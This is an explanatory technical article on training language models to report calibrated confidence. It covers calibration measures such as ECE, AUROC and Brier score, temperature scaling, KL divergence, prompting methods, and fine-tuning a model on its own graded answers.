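# Fine-tuning language models to report calibrated confidence, and the KL penalty that holds their answers in place

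## What does it mean for a language model to be calibrated?

A language model is calibrated when its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. About 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence should be correct. This matters to anyone deciding whether to act on an answer or check it first, since a model's wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that two models that are each right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one of them is less confident when it is wrong.

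Researchers can teach a model to report calibrated confidence by training it further on its own graded answers. This training can also change the answers, so some researchers add a penalty, based on a quantity called KL divergence, that keeps the answers close to what they were before.

Developers seldom publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures, though the older GPT-4 report had some. They present this as an illustration and say they may have missed cases.

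### How a model produces an answer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the logit of token k, and p(k) is the probability that k comes next. To write an answer, the software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole string y of n tokens after a question x is therefore a product:

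p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step, so the same question gets the same answer each time. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so repeated runs can give different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides the logits by the temperature before the softmax, so high temperatures flatten the distribution and temperatures near zero bring sampling close to greedy decoding.

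All these probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. Pretraining adjusts the weights over an enormous body of text so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. Fine-tuning continues adjusting the pretrained weights on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It can change every weight, but that takes a lot of memory and produces a second full-sized model.

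A LoRA adapter (the name is short for low-rank adaptation) is the cheaper route. It leaves the original weights frozen and adds a small trainable correction to some of the weight matrices. Where the original model uses a matrix W, the adapted one uses

W + (α / r) · B·A

where B has only r columns, A has only r rows, and α sets the strength of the correction. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, use r = 8 and α = 32. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, r = 8 means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. And because the correction sits apart from W, anyone can switch it off and have the original model back.

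### The probability of a string and the probability of being right

The model already computes p(y | x), but this is the probability of a particular wording, so it is a poor measure of the model's confidence in its answer.

Suppose someone asks which American city has the most inhabitants, and a model assigns 0.5 to "New York City", 0.4 to "NYC" and 0.1 to "Los Angeles". Greedy decoding gives "New York City", with a string probability of 0.5. But "NYC" is the same answer, so the model's total probability for New York is 0.9, and the string probability partly measures phrasing. It also depends on length, because each extra token multiplies it by a factor of at most 1. *Calibration-Tuning* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper from the same group, gives the example of a medical model whose full-sentence diagnosis of a stroke has a probability of 0.2%. We can infer almost nothing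 from that figure about how likely the stroke is, since there are innumerable other ways to phrase the diagnosis.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the effect in *Surface Form Competition* and showed that it can change which answer a model gives the highest probability. They asked GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America, with "USA" and "Canada" as the options, and it gave "USA" the higher probability. When they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", it gave "Canada" the higher probability.

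A user wants P(correct), the probability that a given answer is right. It should be the same for "NYC" and "New York City". It can also be far lower than the string probability. For example, a model trained on many repetitions of a popular misconception may assign a probability of 0.95 to one standard wording of it.

When the whole answer is a single letter, as in a multiple-choice exam, its probability doesn't depend on how the answer is worded. Kapoor and colleagues tested models with and without the answer options on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. When the options were shown, the probability of the chosen letter helped separate right answers from wrong ones, and it did so better in more capable models. When the options were removed, the probability of the answer string, adjusted for length, generally did not predict correctness, and more capable models did no better.

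One fix, proposed by Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, is to define the probability of a meaning as the sum of p(z | x) over all strings z that express it. Nobody can list all those strings, so they sample 50 answers to each question, reduce each to a short standard form (using a second language model for many of the tasks), and count how often the most common form occurs. In more than 650 evaluations, models that had only been through pretraining were nearly always well calibrated by this measure when they answered directly. They attribute this to pretraining, which should find simple changes that lower the training loss. For example, if a model were right on only 60% of the questions where its top meaning had probability 0.7, shifting some probability away from that meaning would lower its loss.

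The result does not hold for most of the models people use, which have been trained further to follow instructions. Nakkiran and colleagues found many of these models overconfident. Models were also poorly calibrated on mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step before answering. The sampling also takes a lot of compute, and the confidence it produces depends on the temperature. Near zero, all the samples agree, so the method gives full confidence whether or not the answer is right.

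### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, since a single answer is either right or wrong. It can vary by subject, so a model can be calibrated on trivia but poorly calibrated on law. Every measure below uses a confidence p̂ᵢ and a correctness label yᵢ for each answer i, where yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

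**Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts the N answers into bins B₁, …, B_M by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

An ECE of 0 is perfect, and 0.09 means that confidence differs from accuracy by nine percentage points on average. The value depends on how answers are divided into bins. Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within a wide bin, because ECE compares only the bin's average confidence with its average accuracy. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins, and Kapoor and colleagues use ten in *Calibration-Tuning*, so ECE figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

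**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is about ranking. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets won, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = Pr(p̂ of a right answer > p̂ of a wrong answer) + ½ · Pr(tie)

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them doesn't change it. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes an extreme case in which a model outputs slightly more than 0.5 for every positive example and slightly less than 0.5 for every negative one. The model ranks the examples perfectly even though each of its probabilities is off by almost 0.5.

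**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (p̂ᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If an answer has probability q of being right and the forecaster reports p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p = q.

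Log loss is another proper scoring rule. It is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, and pretraining minimizes it.

As *EpiCaR* (2026) notes, the Brier score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. With one bin for each distinct confidence value, the split is

Brier = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error here is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Resolution is how much accuracy at different confidence levels varies around overall accuracy, and uncertainty depends only on the share of correct answers.

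### One hundred answers

Take a model that answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at confidence 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 0.6, of which 24 are right. At 0.6 it is perfectly calibrated, since 24 of 40 is 60%. At 0.9 only 75% are right, a gap of 0.15. So

ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09

Brier = (45 × 0.1² + 15 × 0.9² + 24 × 0.4² + 16 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.222

AUROC compares the confidence of each of the 69 right answers with that of each of the 31 wrong ones, which makes 2,139 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 720 pairs and ties in 1,059. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.58, so the confidence is slightly better than chance at picking out mistakes.

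Suppose a second model gives exactly the same answers but reports 0.69 confidence for all of them. All the answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.69, so ECE is 0. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie. Its Brier score is 0.214, which is better than the first model's, even though nobody could use its confidence to decide which answers to check. The first model scores worse because uncertainty contributes 0.214 to both scores, while the first model's overconfidence adds 0.0135 and its modest ability to sort the answers subtracts only 0.0054.

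A low ECE alone does not show that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. This is a general weakness of the measure. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) describes events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who always reports 0.5 gets an ECE close to zero on a large sample. If the calculation groups only identical forecasts, a forecaster who reports every true probability exactly gets an ECE of at least 1/3, because almost no two forecasts are the same and each is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1. The squared error used in the Brier score rewards the truthful forecaster, but the paper also points out that it need not shrink to zero for a calibrated one, so it cannot measure calibration by itself. It makes sense to read ECE and AUROC together.

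### Temperature scaling

The cheapest cure for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularized for neural networks. It is the same division of logits by a temperature T as in sampling, applied this time to the scores behind the confidence:

p̂ = max_k softmax(z / T)_k

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's scores by one positive number, T, chosen to minimize log loss on graded examples held out from training. The largest score stays the largest, so the model's answer does not change. On a 110-layer image classifier with 100 classes, this cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3%.

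For a confidence that comes from two options, such as "yes, the answer is right" and "no", a temperature of 2 turns 0.9 into 0.75 and 0.6 into 0.55. Applied to the 100 answers, it gives this:

| Reported confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.222 |
| 0.69 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.214 |
| 0.75 and 0.55 (temperature 2) | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.209 |

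The rescaled confidence beats the constant on Brier score. Rescaling leaves AUROC unchanged, because using one temperature for all answers cannot change how they rank by confidence. It also cannot move a two-option confidence across 0.5, so if a model reports 0.9 on answers that are right 30% of the time, rescaling cannot lower that confidence to 0.3. Separating right answers from wrong ones more sharply requires a better confidence signal, which is the reason to train for one.

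### KL divergence

Training changes a model's probabilities, and Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is a standard way to say by how much. For two distributions p and q over the same outcomes,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_x p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) )

The KL divergence is the average, weighted by p, of the logarithm of each outcome's probability under p divided by its probability under q. It is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. It is also the average extra log loss from forecasting with q when the outcomes follow p. If q gives zero probability to something that can happen under p, the divergence is infinite.

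For language models, the outcomes can be the possible next tokens, and p and q can be two models' distributions over those tokens after the same text. Suppose p gives one token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, while q gives each 0.5. With natural logarithms, KL(p ‖ q) is 0.193 and KL(q ‖ p) is 0.223. Swapping p and q changes the value, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

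KL divergence also doesn't measure whether a reader would say the answer has changed. It increases when a model shifts probability from "New York City" to "NYC", although the answer is the same. If the probabilities of two tokens change from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the KL divergence is only 0.0008, but greedy decoding picks the other token.

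## Why is asking the model how sure it is not enough?

Fine-tuning requires graded answers and computing time, so it makes sense to first try to get a confidence estimate from the model as it is. There are five main ways to do this.

| Method | Where P(correct) comes from | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Option probability | The probability of the chosen letter on a multiple-choice question | None |
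| Length-adjusted likelihood | The average probability of the tokens in a written answer | None |
| True/False question | The probabilities of "True" and "False" when the model judges its own answer | One short extra run |
| Verbalized confidence | A number or phrase that the model writes | A few extra tokens |
| Agreement among samples | The share of repeated answers that match | Several times the cost of one answer |

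The top three methods need token probabilities. Some developers don't release these, so their users can only use the last two. All five methods work in some settings, but they are least reliable when a chat model answers an open question in its own words, which is how most people use chat models.

### Reading confidence from the answer itself

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic reported an early, optimistic result in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They tested pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion weights on multiple-choice questions, and took the probability a model gave each option's letter as its confidence in that option. The largest models were well calibrated on MMLU, on a large mixed collection called BIG-Bench, and even on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size, and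 when the prompt contained a few solved examples (few-shot prompting) rather than none (zero-shot).

Much of the good calibration came from the multiple-choice format, in which a model only has to compare a few concrete answers. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", the model also had to judge whether any of the others was right, and accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. Even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and 20 solved examples in the prompt didn't help.

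An open question comes with no options at all. The probability of the answer string is still available, and the usual way to stop it from penalizing long answers is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

( p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) )^(1/n)

Predictable words can raise an answer's score even when the model is unsure of the word that matters. Suppose a model gives a one-token name a probability of 0.3. If the answer is just the name, the score is 0.3. If the name ends a sentence whose other four tokens each had a probability of 0.99, the score is 0.78, though the model is no surer of the name. Fluent falsehoods also score well. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word follows naturally from the ones before it.

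### The True/False question

Kadavath and colleagues got around the wording problem with an uncertainty query. They sampled an answer from the model, put it back into a new prompt as a "proposed answer", and asked whether it was true or false. The confidence is

P(correct) = p("True") / ( p("True") + p("False") )

The largest model did well when the proposed answers came from existing multiple-choice tests, although it was overconfident at the extremes. It did worse on its own answers, where its zero-shot P(correct) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may be harder for it to judge because it already rates them as plausible. Consistent with this, models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models.

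Few-shot prompting made the model's confidence reasonably calibrated, but mostly didn't improve how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, more on short answers than on code or worked mathematics. However, the solved examples in the few-shot prompts came from the same test as the questions, and someone who asks a chatbot an arbitrary question has no matching, graded examples to include.

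Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, the probability that they would get a question right, which the paper calls P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the whole model along with an added output that gives the probability. On new trivia questions, the predictions were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, their Brier score was 0.43, worse than the 0.25 from always reporting 50%.

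P(IK) is about a question, so it can differ from P(correct) for a particular answer. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, someone asks a model to name a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random is right about 75% of the time, even if it can tell with certainty whether any given number is composite.

### Asking for a number

Also in 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans showed in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that a model could learn to write out a useful confidence. They measured how often GPT-3 was right on each of 21 kinds of arithmetic problem. Then they fine-tuned it on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, each followed by GPT-3's own answer and its percentage accuracy on questions of that kind. This label is crude, because the correct answer to an easy multiplication such as 10 × 10 would get a low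 confidence if most problems of that type were hard for GPT-3.

They tested the fine-tuned model on two new sets of problems. One had questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime below 208, and the other had multiplication and division. For comparison, they fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on the True/False question and also tried a constant confidence chosen on the training set. The ECE here uses bins with equal numbers of answers.

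| Source of confidence | Several right answers: Brier | Several right answers: ECE | Multiplication and division: Brier | Multiplication and division: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written number, fine-tuned | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| True/False, fine-tuned | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Answer probability, no training | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Constant | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

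The written number was clearly the best measure on questions with several right answers. It was still underconfident there, because GPT-3 was right far more often on these questions than on its training questions. On multiplication and division it did no better than the constant by Brier score, and worse than the answer probability, which needed no training. So the experiment shows that a model can express some of its uncertainty in words, but not that its words are the best measure of that uncertainty. Lin and colleagues also kept GPT-3's original answers fixed and scored only the confidence, so they didn't measure whether fine-tuning would have changed the answers.

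Most users have a chat model without this training and can only ask it for a percentage. Xiong and colleagues tried this with five models on eight sets of questions, from arithmetic to professional law. The models mostly gave confidences between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, which Xiong and colleagues suggest imitates how people talk. GPT-3 had an average ECE of 0.52, and its average AUROC of 0.51 was almost chance. GPT-4 was the best of the five, with an ECE of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.63.

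They then tried better prompts. One asked the model to reason before answering, and another showed it the answer in a fresh chat and asked how likely it was to be correct. A third asked for several guesses with a probability for each. A fourth asked for a confidence in each reasoning step, which they multiplied together, so that five steps at 95% give 77%. These prompts generally lowered ECE, but none was consistently best, and AUROC stayed close to chance. When GPT-4 reasoned first on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it got 93.6% right and reported 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its AUROC was 0.5 because every confidence was the same.

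Kadavath and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues found that more capable models were better calibrated, which raised hopes that the problem would resolve itself. Kapoor and colleagues challenged this in 2024. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on MMLU without answer options, using zero-shot True/False questions and requests for a percentage. ECE did not fall as the models became more accurate. AUROC rose slightly, but the best prompted model was still far behind the weakest model fine-tuned to estimate its own correctness.

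Differences in prompting help reconcile these results. Kadavath and colleagues got their best results by showing the options or putting solved examples in the prompt, and Kapoor and colleagues did neither. GPT-4's lower ECE may also come partly from answering more questions correctly. If a model always reports around 90% confidence, its ECE falls as it gets more questions right, even if it is no better at noticing its mistakes.

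Kapoor and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that scaling up models will help much. Language models learn to imitate human writing, and most people are poorly calibrated on subjects they don't know well. This is a good argument against trusting what a model writes about its confidence, but it is weaker against the model's token probabilities, which pretraining directly pushes toward calibration.

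### Asking several times

Another option is to ask the model the question several more times, as Nakkiran and colleagues did, and use the share of samples that match the answer as P(correct).

Xiong and colleagues compared this with a stated percentage on GPT-3.5, with the model reasoning before it answered in both cases. Across five sets of questions, using five samples raised average AUROC from 0.56 to 0.73 and cut average ECE from 0.25 to 0.19. The gain was largest on GSM8K, where AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.93. On professional law it rose only from 0.52 to 0.66. This makes sense if calculation errors tend to differ between samples, while a model that has learned a false fact repeats it.

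Kapoor and colleagues got less encouraging results. They drew ten samples per question, grouped the ones that meant the same thing, and used the size of the group as the confidence. This measure was often well calibrated but very weak at separating right answers from wrong ones. Verbalized confidence ranked answers fairly well but was poorly calibrated, even after temperature scaling.

Combining the two helps somewhat. Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-4 for several ranked guesses, repeated this five times, and worked out the probabilities that best explained the rankings. The average ECE across six question sets was 0.069, which is good for a method without training, but the AUROC was only 0.68.

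Drawing extra samples takes compute, and so does comparing free-form answers for meaning. Comparing every pair among ten samples takes 45 comparisons, each done by a second model.

There is also a theoretical reason why agreement stops being calibrated in many models. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should calibrate it, provided the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how likely it is to reach a given answer. Without that prediction, the model can't lower its loss by shifting probability away from an answer to which it assigns too much. When it reasons step by step, the answer often depends on work it has not done yet. The argument also assumes training that minimizes log loss over text, so it doesn't give the same reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, which has a different objective. Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove only one step of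 the argument and support the others with weaker theorems and experiments.

### What later training does to calibration

Developers usually turn a pretrained model into an assistant in two stages. They first fine-tune it on requests paired with good replies (instruction tuning), then train it using people's choices between pairs of replies (preference training). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict those choices, then train the assistant to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and trains the assistant directly on the choices.

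Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, credit OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report with discovering that preference training harms calibration. Instruction tuning alone can also harm it. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tuned three small open models and tested them on two versions of MMLU covering dozens of languages. They measured each model's confidence by the relative likelihoods it assigned to the listed answers. In one run, Llama 3.1 8B's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.023 to 0.073, while its accuracy rose only from 43.1% to 44.0%. In the worst case, Gemma 2 2B's ECE rose from 0.051 to 0.317. Mistral 7B's ECE, however, fell on one of the two tests.

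Ordinary fine-tuning probably makes models overconfident because it treats the reply in the training data as the only acceptable one, so the loss keeps falling as the model puts more probability on that reply. Label smoothing moves some of the target probability to other tokens. With K possible tokens and a smoothing rate β, the target for the reference token drops from 1 to 1 − β + β/K, and every other token gets β/K. With β = 0.1, Huang and colleagues reduced Gemma's expected calibration error (ECE) in the worst case from 0.317 to 0.044, while accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points.

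Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence that follows preference training to an effect called preference collapse. Suppose 70% of people prefer reply A to reply B. A model that matched them would split its probability between the two replies 70 to 30. Preference training tends to push A's share well above 70%. The same effect carries over to multiple-choice exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that answer is right.

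Some of this damage is easy to undo. Kadavath and colleagues found that an RLHF-trained model looked badly miscalibrated on multiple-choice questions, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

Xiao and colleagues instead fine-tune several preference-trained models again on exam questions with their correct answers. This cut expected calibration error (ECE), measured on the relative probabilities of the option letters, from 14–20% to 2–7%. Unlike training on grades alone, this method is meant to change what the model answers, because it teaches the model the right answers.

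Xiao and colleagues also ask when a model can be perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. They define a* as the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero. Below a*, in the "calibratable regime", a model can become perfectly calibrated and keep its accuracy. Above a*, in the "non-calibratable regime", some calibration error has to remain. For a reasonably trained model, this error is at most 2 · |accuracy − a*|. If a* were 60%, a model with 50% accuracy could reduce its calibration error from as much as 0.2 to zero, while a model with 70% accuracy could not reach zero. Xiao and colleagues find that preference-trained models usually start in the calibratable regime and leave it if fine-tuning for accuracy goes on too long. For models that have left it, they add a term to the loss that pulls confidence toward the accuracy measured in each confidence bin.

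The second regime follows largely from the definition. If a* is the highest accuracy possible with zero calibration error, any model that beats it must have some calibration error. But a* isn't fixed, because it depends on what current architectures and training methods can do. A model that answered everything correctly with full confidence would have an ECE of zero. The distinction is more useful for describing a trade-off that appears during fine-tuning than for setting a limit on how good models can become.

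### Newer models

Most of these measurements come from models that are now years old, so we can't use them to determine how well the frontier models of 2026 are calibrated. Developers seldom publish the figures needed to determine that.

Some evidence comes from models of the generation in between. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 factual questions with four options each to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a 671-billion-weight DeepSeek model and an 80-billion-weight Qwen model. They measured confidence by the probability of the chosen option, after temperature scaling, and by asking the model in a separate run to rate its answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The rating separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probability did.

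Kumaran and colleagues then repeated the questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain. Models abstained more often on questions where their confidence had been low. The verbal rating helped predict abstention in all four models even after accounting for the option probability, so it contains some information that the option probability lacks. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of questions, even though the prompt urged caution and warned that some might have no correct answer. This was too few for them to include the model in the analysis. They also found that the models' internal activations held more information about confidence than either the verbal rating or the option probability.

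## How is a model trained on its own graded answers?

If a model's activations carry more information about its confidence than its words do, training may help the model express some of that information. The basic method is to have the model answer questions with known answers, grade its responses, and train it to predict the grades. *Calibration-Tuning* and *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, both by Kapoor and colleagues in 2024, describe this method.

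### One question from start to finish

Suppose the question is "Which planet has the most known moons?" The original model reads it after a few solved examples and answers by greedy decoding, so it gives a single answer, "Jupiter". The answer key has Saturn, so the correctness label is "no".

Next comes the uncertainty query. The software puts the question and the model's answer into a new prompt and adds "Is the proposed answer correct?", with the options "(i) no" and "(ii) yes". The model's confidence is

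P(correct) = p("ii") / ( p("i") + p("ii") )

Suppose the model gives "ii" a probability of 0.40, "i" a probability of 0.10, and tokens that don't answer the query the remaining 0.50. P(correct) is then 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.8. Kapoor and colleagues count only the two reply tokens, in training as well, so that probability on unrelated tokens doesn't matter.

The training loss is the log loss on the reply. With y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one,

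loss = −[ y · log P(correct) + (1 − y) · log(1 − P(correct)) ]

For "Jupiter", y is 0 and the loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61. If the answer had been right, the loss would have been 0.22. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, so the same prompt would now produce a P(correct) below 0.8. Kapoor and colleagues train a LoRA adapter this way for 10,000 steps of 32 examples each.

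The prompt includes the model's own answer, but the loss covers only the reply to the query. Many of the answers are wrong, so a loss that also covered the answer tokens would train the model to repeat mistakes such as "Jupiter". The adapter can still change the answers indirectly, since the same weights produce them, so Kapoor and colleagues add a penalty term to the loss to limit this.

After training, the software asks the query about each new answer and reads off the two probabilities.

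### How yes/no labels teach a probability

No label in the training data says 0.7, yet the model can learn to report 0.7. Suppose the model gives ten answers that look alike to it, in the sense that nothing in its activations tells them apart, and seven are right. It has to give all ten the same confidence p, and its average loss is

−[ 0.7 · log p + 0.3 · log(1 − p) ]

If 70% of the answers are right, the average loss is 0.76 at p = 0.9 and 0.69 at p = 0.5, and it reaches its minimum of 0.61 at p = 0.7. In general, if a share q of the answers is right, the slope of the average loss is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p = q.

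Each right answer raises the gap between the logits of "ii" and "i" by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the model's confidence, and each wrong answer lowers it by an amount proportional to p. If the model gets seven of ten answers right at a confidence of 0.9, the right answers push the gap up by 0.1 each and the wrong ones push it down by 0.9 each. The totals are 0.7 up and 2.7 down, so the confidence falls. At a confidence of 0.7, both totals are 2.1 and the confidence stops moving.

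The same loss also rewards a model for distinguishing answers that are likely to be right from those that are likely to be wrong. Suppose a feature splits the ten answers into five that are all right and five of which two are right. If the model uses that feature to report nearly 1 for the first group and 0.4 for the second, its average loss falls from 0.61 to about 0.34. Training therefore pushes toward both better calibration and a better AUROC, to the extent that the model can use features that predict its mistakes.

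This argument is about the average loss over new answers, while training lowers the loss on a fixed set. A model with enough trainable weights can memorize which training answers were wrong and report a confidence near 0 or 1 for each, and it may then be overconfident on new ones. In the later paper, 10,000 steps of 32 examples would amount to about 16 passes over a training set of roughly 20,000, which gives the model some opportunity to memorize. Kapoor and colleagues hold out 2,000 graded answers and use them for temperature scaling after training, which can reduce this overconfidence.

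### Why the answers have to be the model's own

The model is trained on its own answers so that it learns how confident to be in them. Using schoolbook and benchmark answers already known to be right or wrong would save the work of generating and grading new ones, but it would not teach the model about its own answers. With textbook answers alone, every label is "yes", so the model would get the lowest loss by always reporting full confidence.

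Adding the wrong options from multiple-choice tests gives the model both correct and incorrect answers to learn from, but in arbitrary proportions. A set with one right and three wrong options per question teaches the model to report an average confidence of 25%, whatever its own accuracy. The wrong options may also be easy for the model to reject, whereas the errors that matter are the ones it found plausible enough to give. Kadavath and colleagues found that models were worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models, so a model's success at spotting other people's mistakes is weak evidence that it will spot its own.

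Training on grades of another model's answers has a similar problem. If a weak model gets 30% of chemistry questions right and a strong one gets 90%, the weak model's grades would teach the strong one to report low confidence on most chemistry questions.

The labels describe a particular model's answers, but a different model can learn from them. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) uses training prompts that name the model being examined and call for a "yes" or "no" on whether it will answer a given question correctly.

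A model's own answers can be unrepresentative if they come from questions it has already trained on. In *Calibration-Tuning*, Kapoor and colleagues first instruction-tuned Llama 2 7B on one group of datasets, then trained its confidence on another. When they used the same data for both stages, ECE on new questions was 13.2% instead of 12.1%. This is probably because the model had already seen the correct answers to the questions used to train its confidence, so its graded answers made it look more reliable than it was. The difference is small, though, and comes from one model.

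Labels can also go out of date if confidence training changes the model's answers, because the grades were given to the old ones. Kapoor and colleagues avoid this by having the original model write the answers while the tuned model only estimates P(correct). They would prefer a single model that does both, but point out that its correctness labels would then keep changing during training.

### One grade or a success rate

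Kapoor and colleagues grade one greedy answer per question, so each label is 0 or 1. Some later researchers sample several answers and use the share that are correct as the label. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, sample ten answers to each mathematics problem. If seven match the answer key, the label is 70, and they train the model to write "70" when asked how confident it is in its previous answer. As in the 2024 procedure, the loss covers only the confidence, not the reasoning or the answer.

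A success rate is much less noisy than a single grade. If the model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, a single grade has a standard deviation of 0.46 around that chance, while the success rate over ten samples has a standard deviation of 0.14. But with the work it takes to generate and grade ten samples per question, a researcher could grade one answer each to ten times as many questions, and a model that learns across questions averages out much of the noise.

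The choice of labels depends partly on how the model reports its confidence. With the "i" and "ii" query, 0/1 labels are enough because the output is a probability. When the model writes a number, ordinary training treats "100" and "0" as unrelated pieces of text. If seven of ten similar answers have the label "100" and three have "0", the loss is lowest when the model writes "100" 70% of the time and "0" the other 30%. With greedy decoding, it would write "100" every time. To learn to write a confidence of 70%, the model therefore needs labels near 70 in its training data.

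The success rate measures how well the model does on a question, not whether a particular answer is right. If seven of ten sampled answers to a problem are correct, all ten get the label 70, so training doesn't reward the model for distinguishing its right answers to that problem from its wrong ones. The label can also be too low for an answer produced by greedy decoding. If the seven correct samples say "Saturn" and greedy decoding also says "Saturn", the greedy answer is right, but its label is still 70.

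A compromise comes from Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They sample 50 answers to each question and label each answer with a mix of the question's success rate q and the answer's own grade z:

label = λ · q + (1 − λ) · z, with λ = 0.5

This is what the three kinds of label look like for a question that the model gets right 70% of the time, with 50 samples:

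| Label | For a right answer | For a wrong answer | Variance of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer's own grade | 1 | 0 | 0.210 |
| The question's success rate | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.004 |
| Equal mix of the two | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.056 |

Wang and colleagues prove that, for a given question, all three labels average to the true chance of a right answer. A model given only the question therefore gets its best expected score under any proper scoring rule by reporting that chance, whichever label it trains on.

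The labels stop being equivalent once the model can distinguish between more and less likely answers to the same question. Suppose it answers a question correctly half the time but can assign one particular answer its true 90% chance of being right. Single grades would train it to report 0.9 for that answer, the success rate would train it to report 0.5, and the mix would train it to report about 0.7. Wang and colleagues accept this bias in return for less noise.

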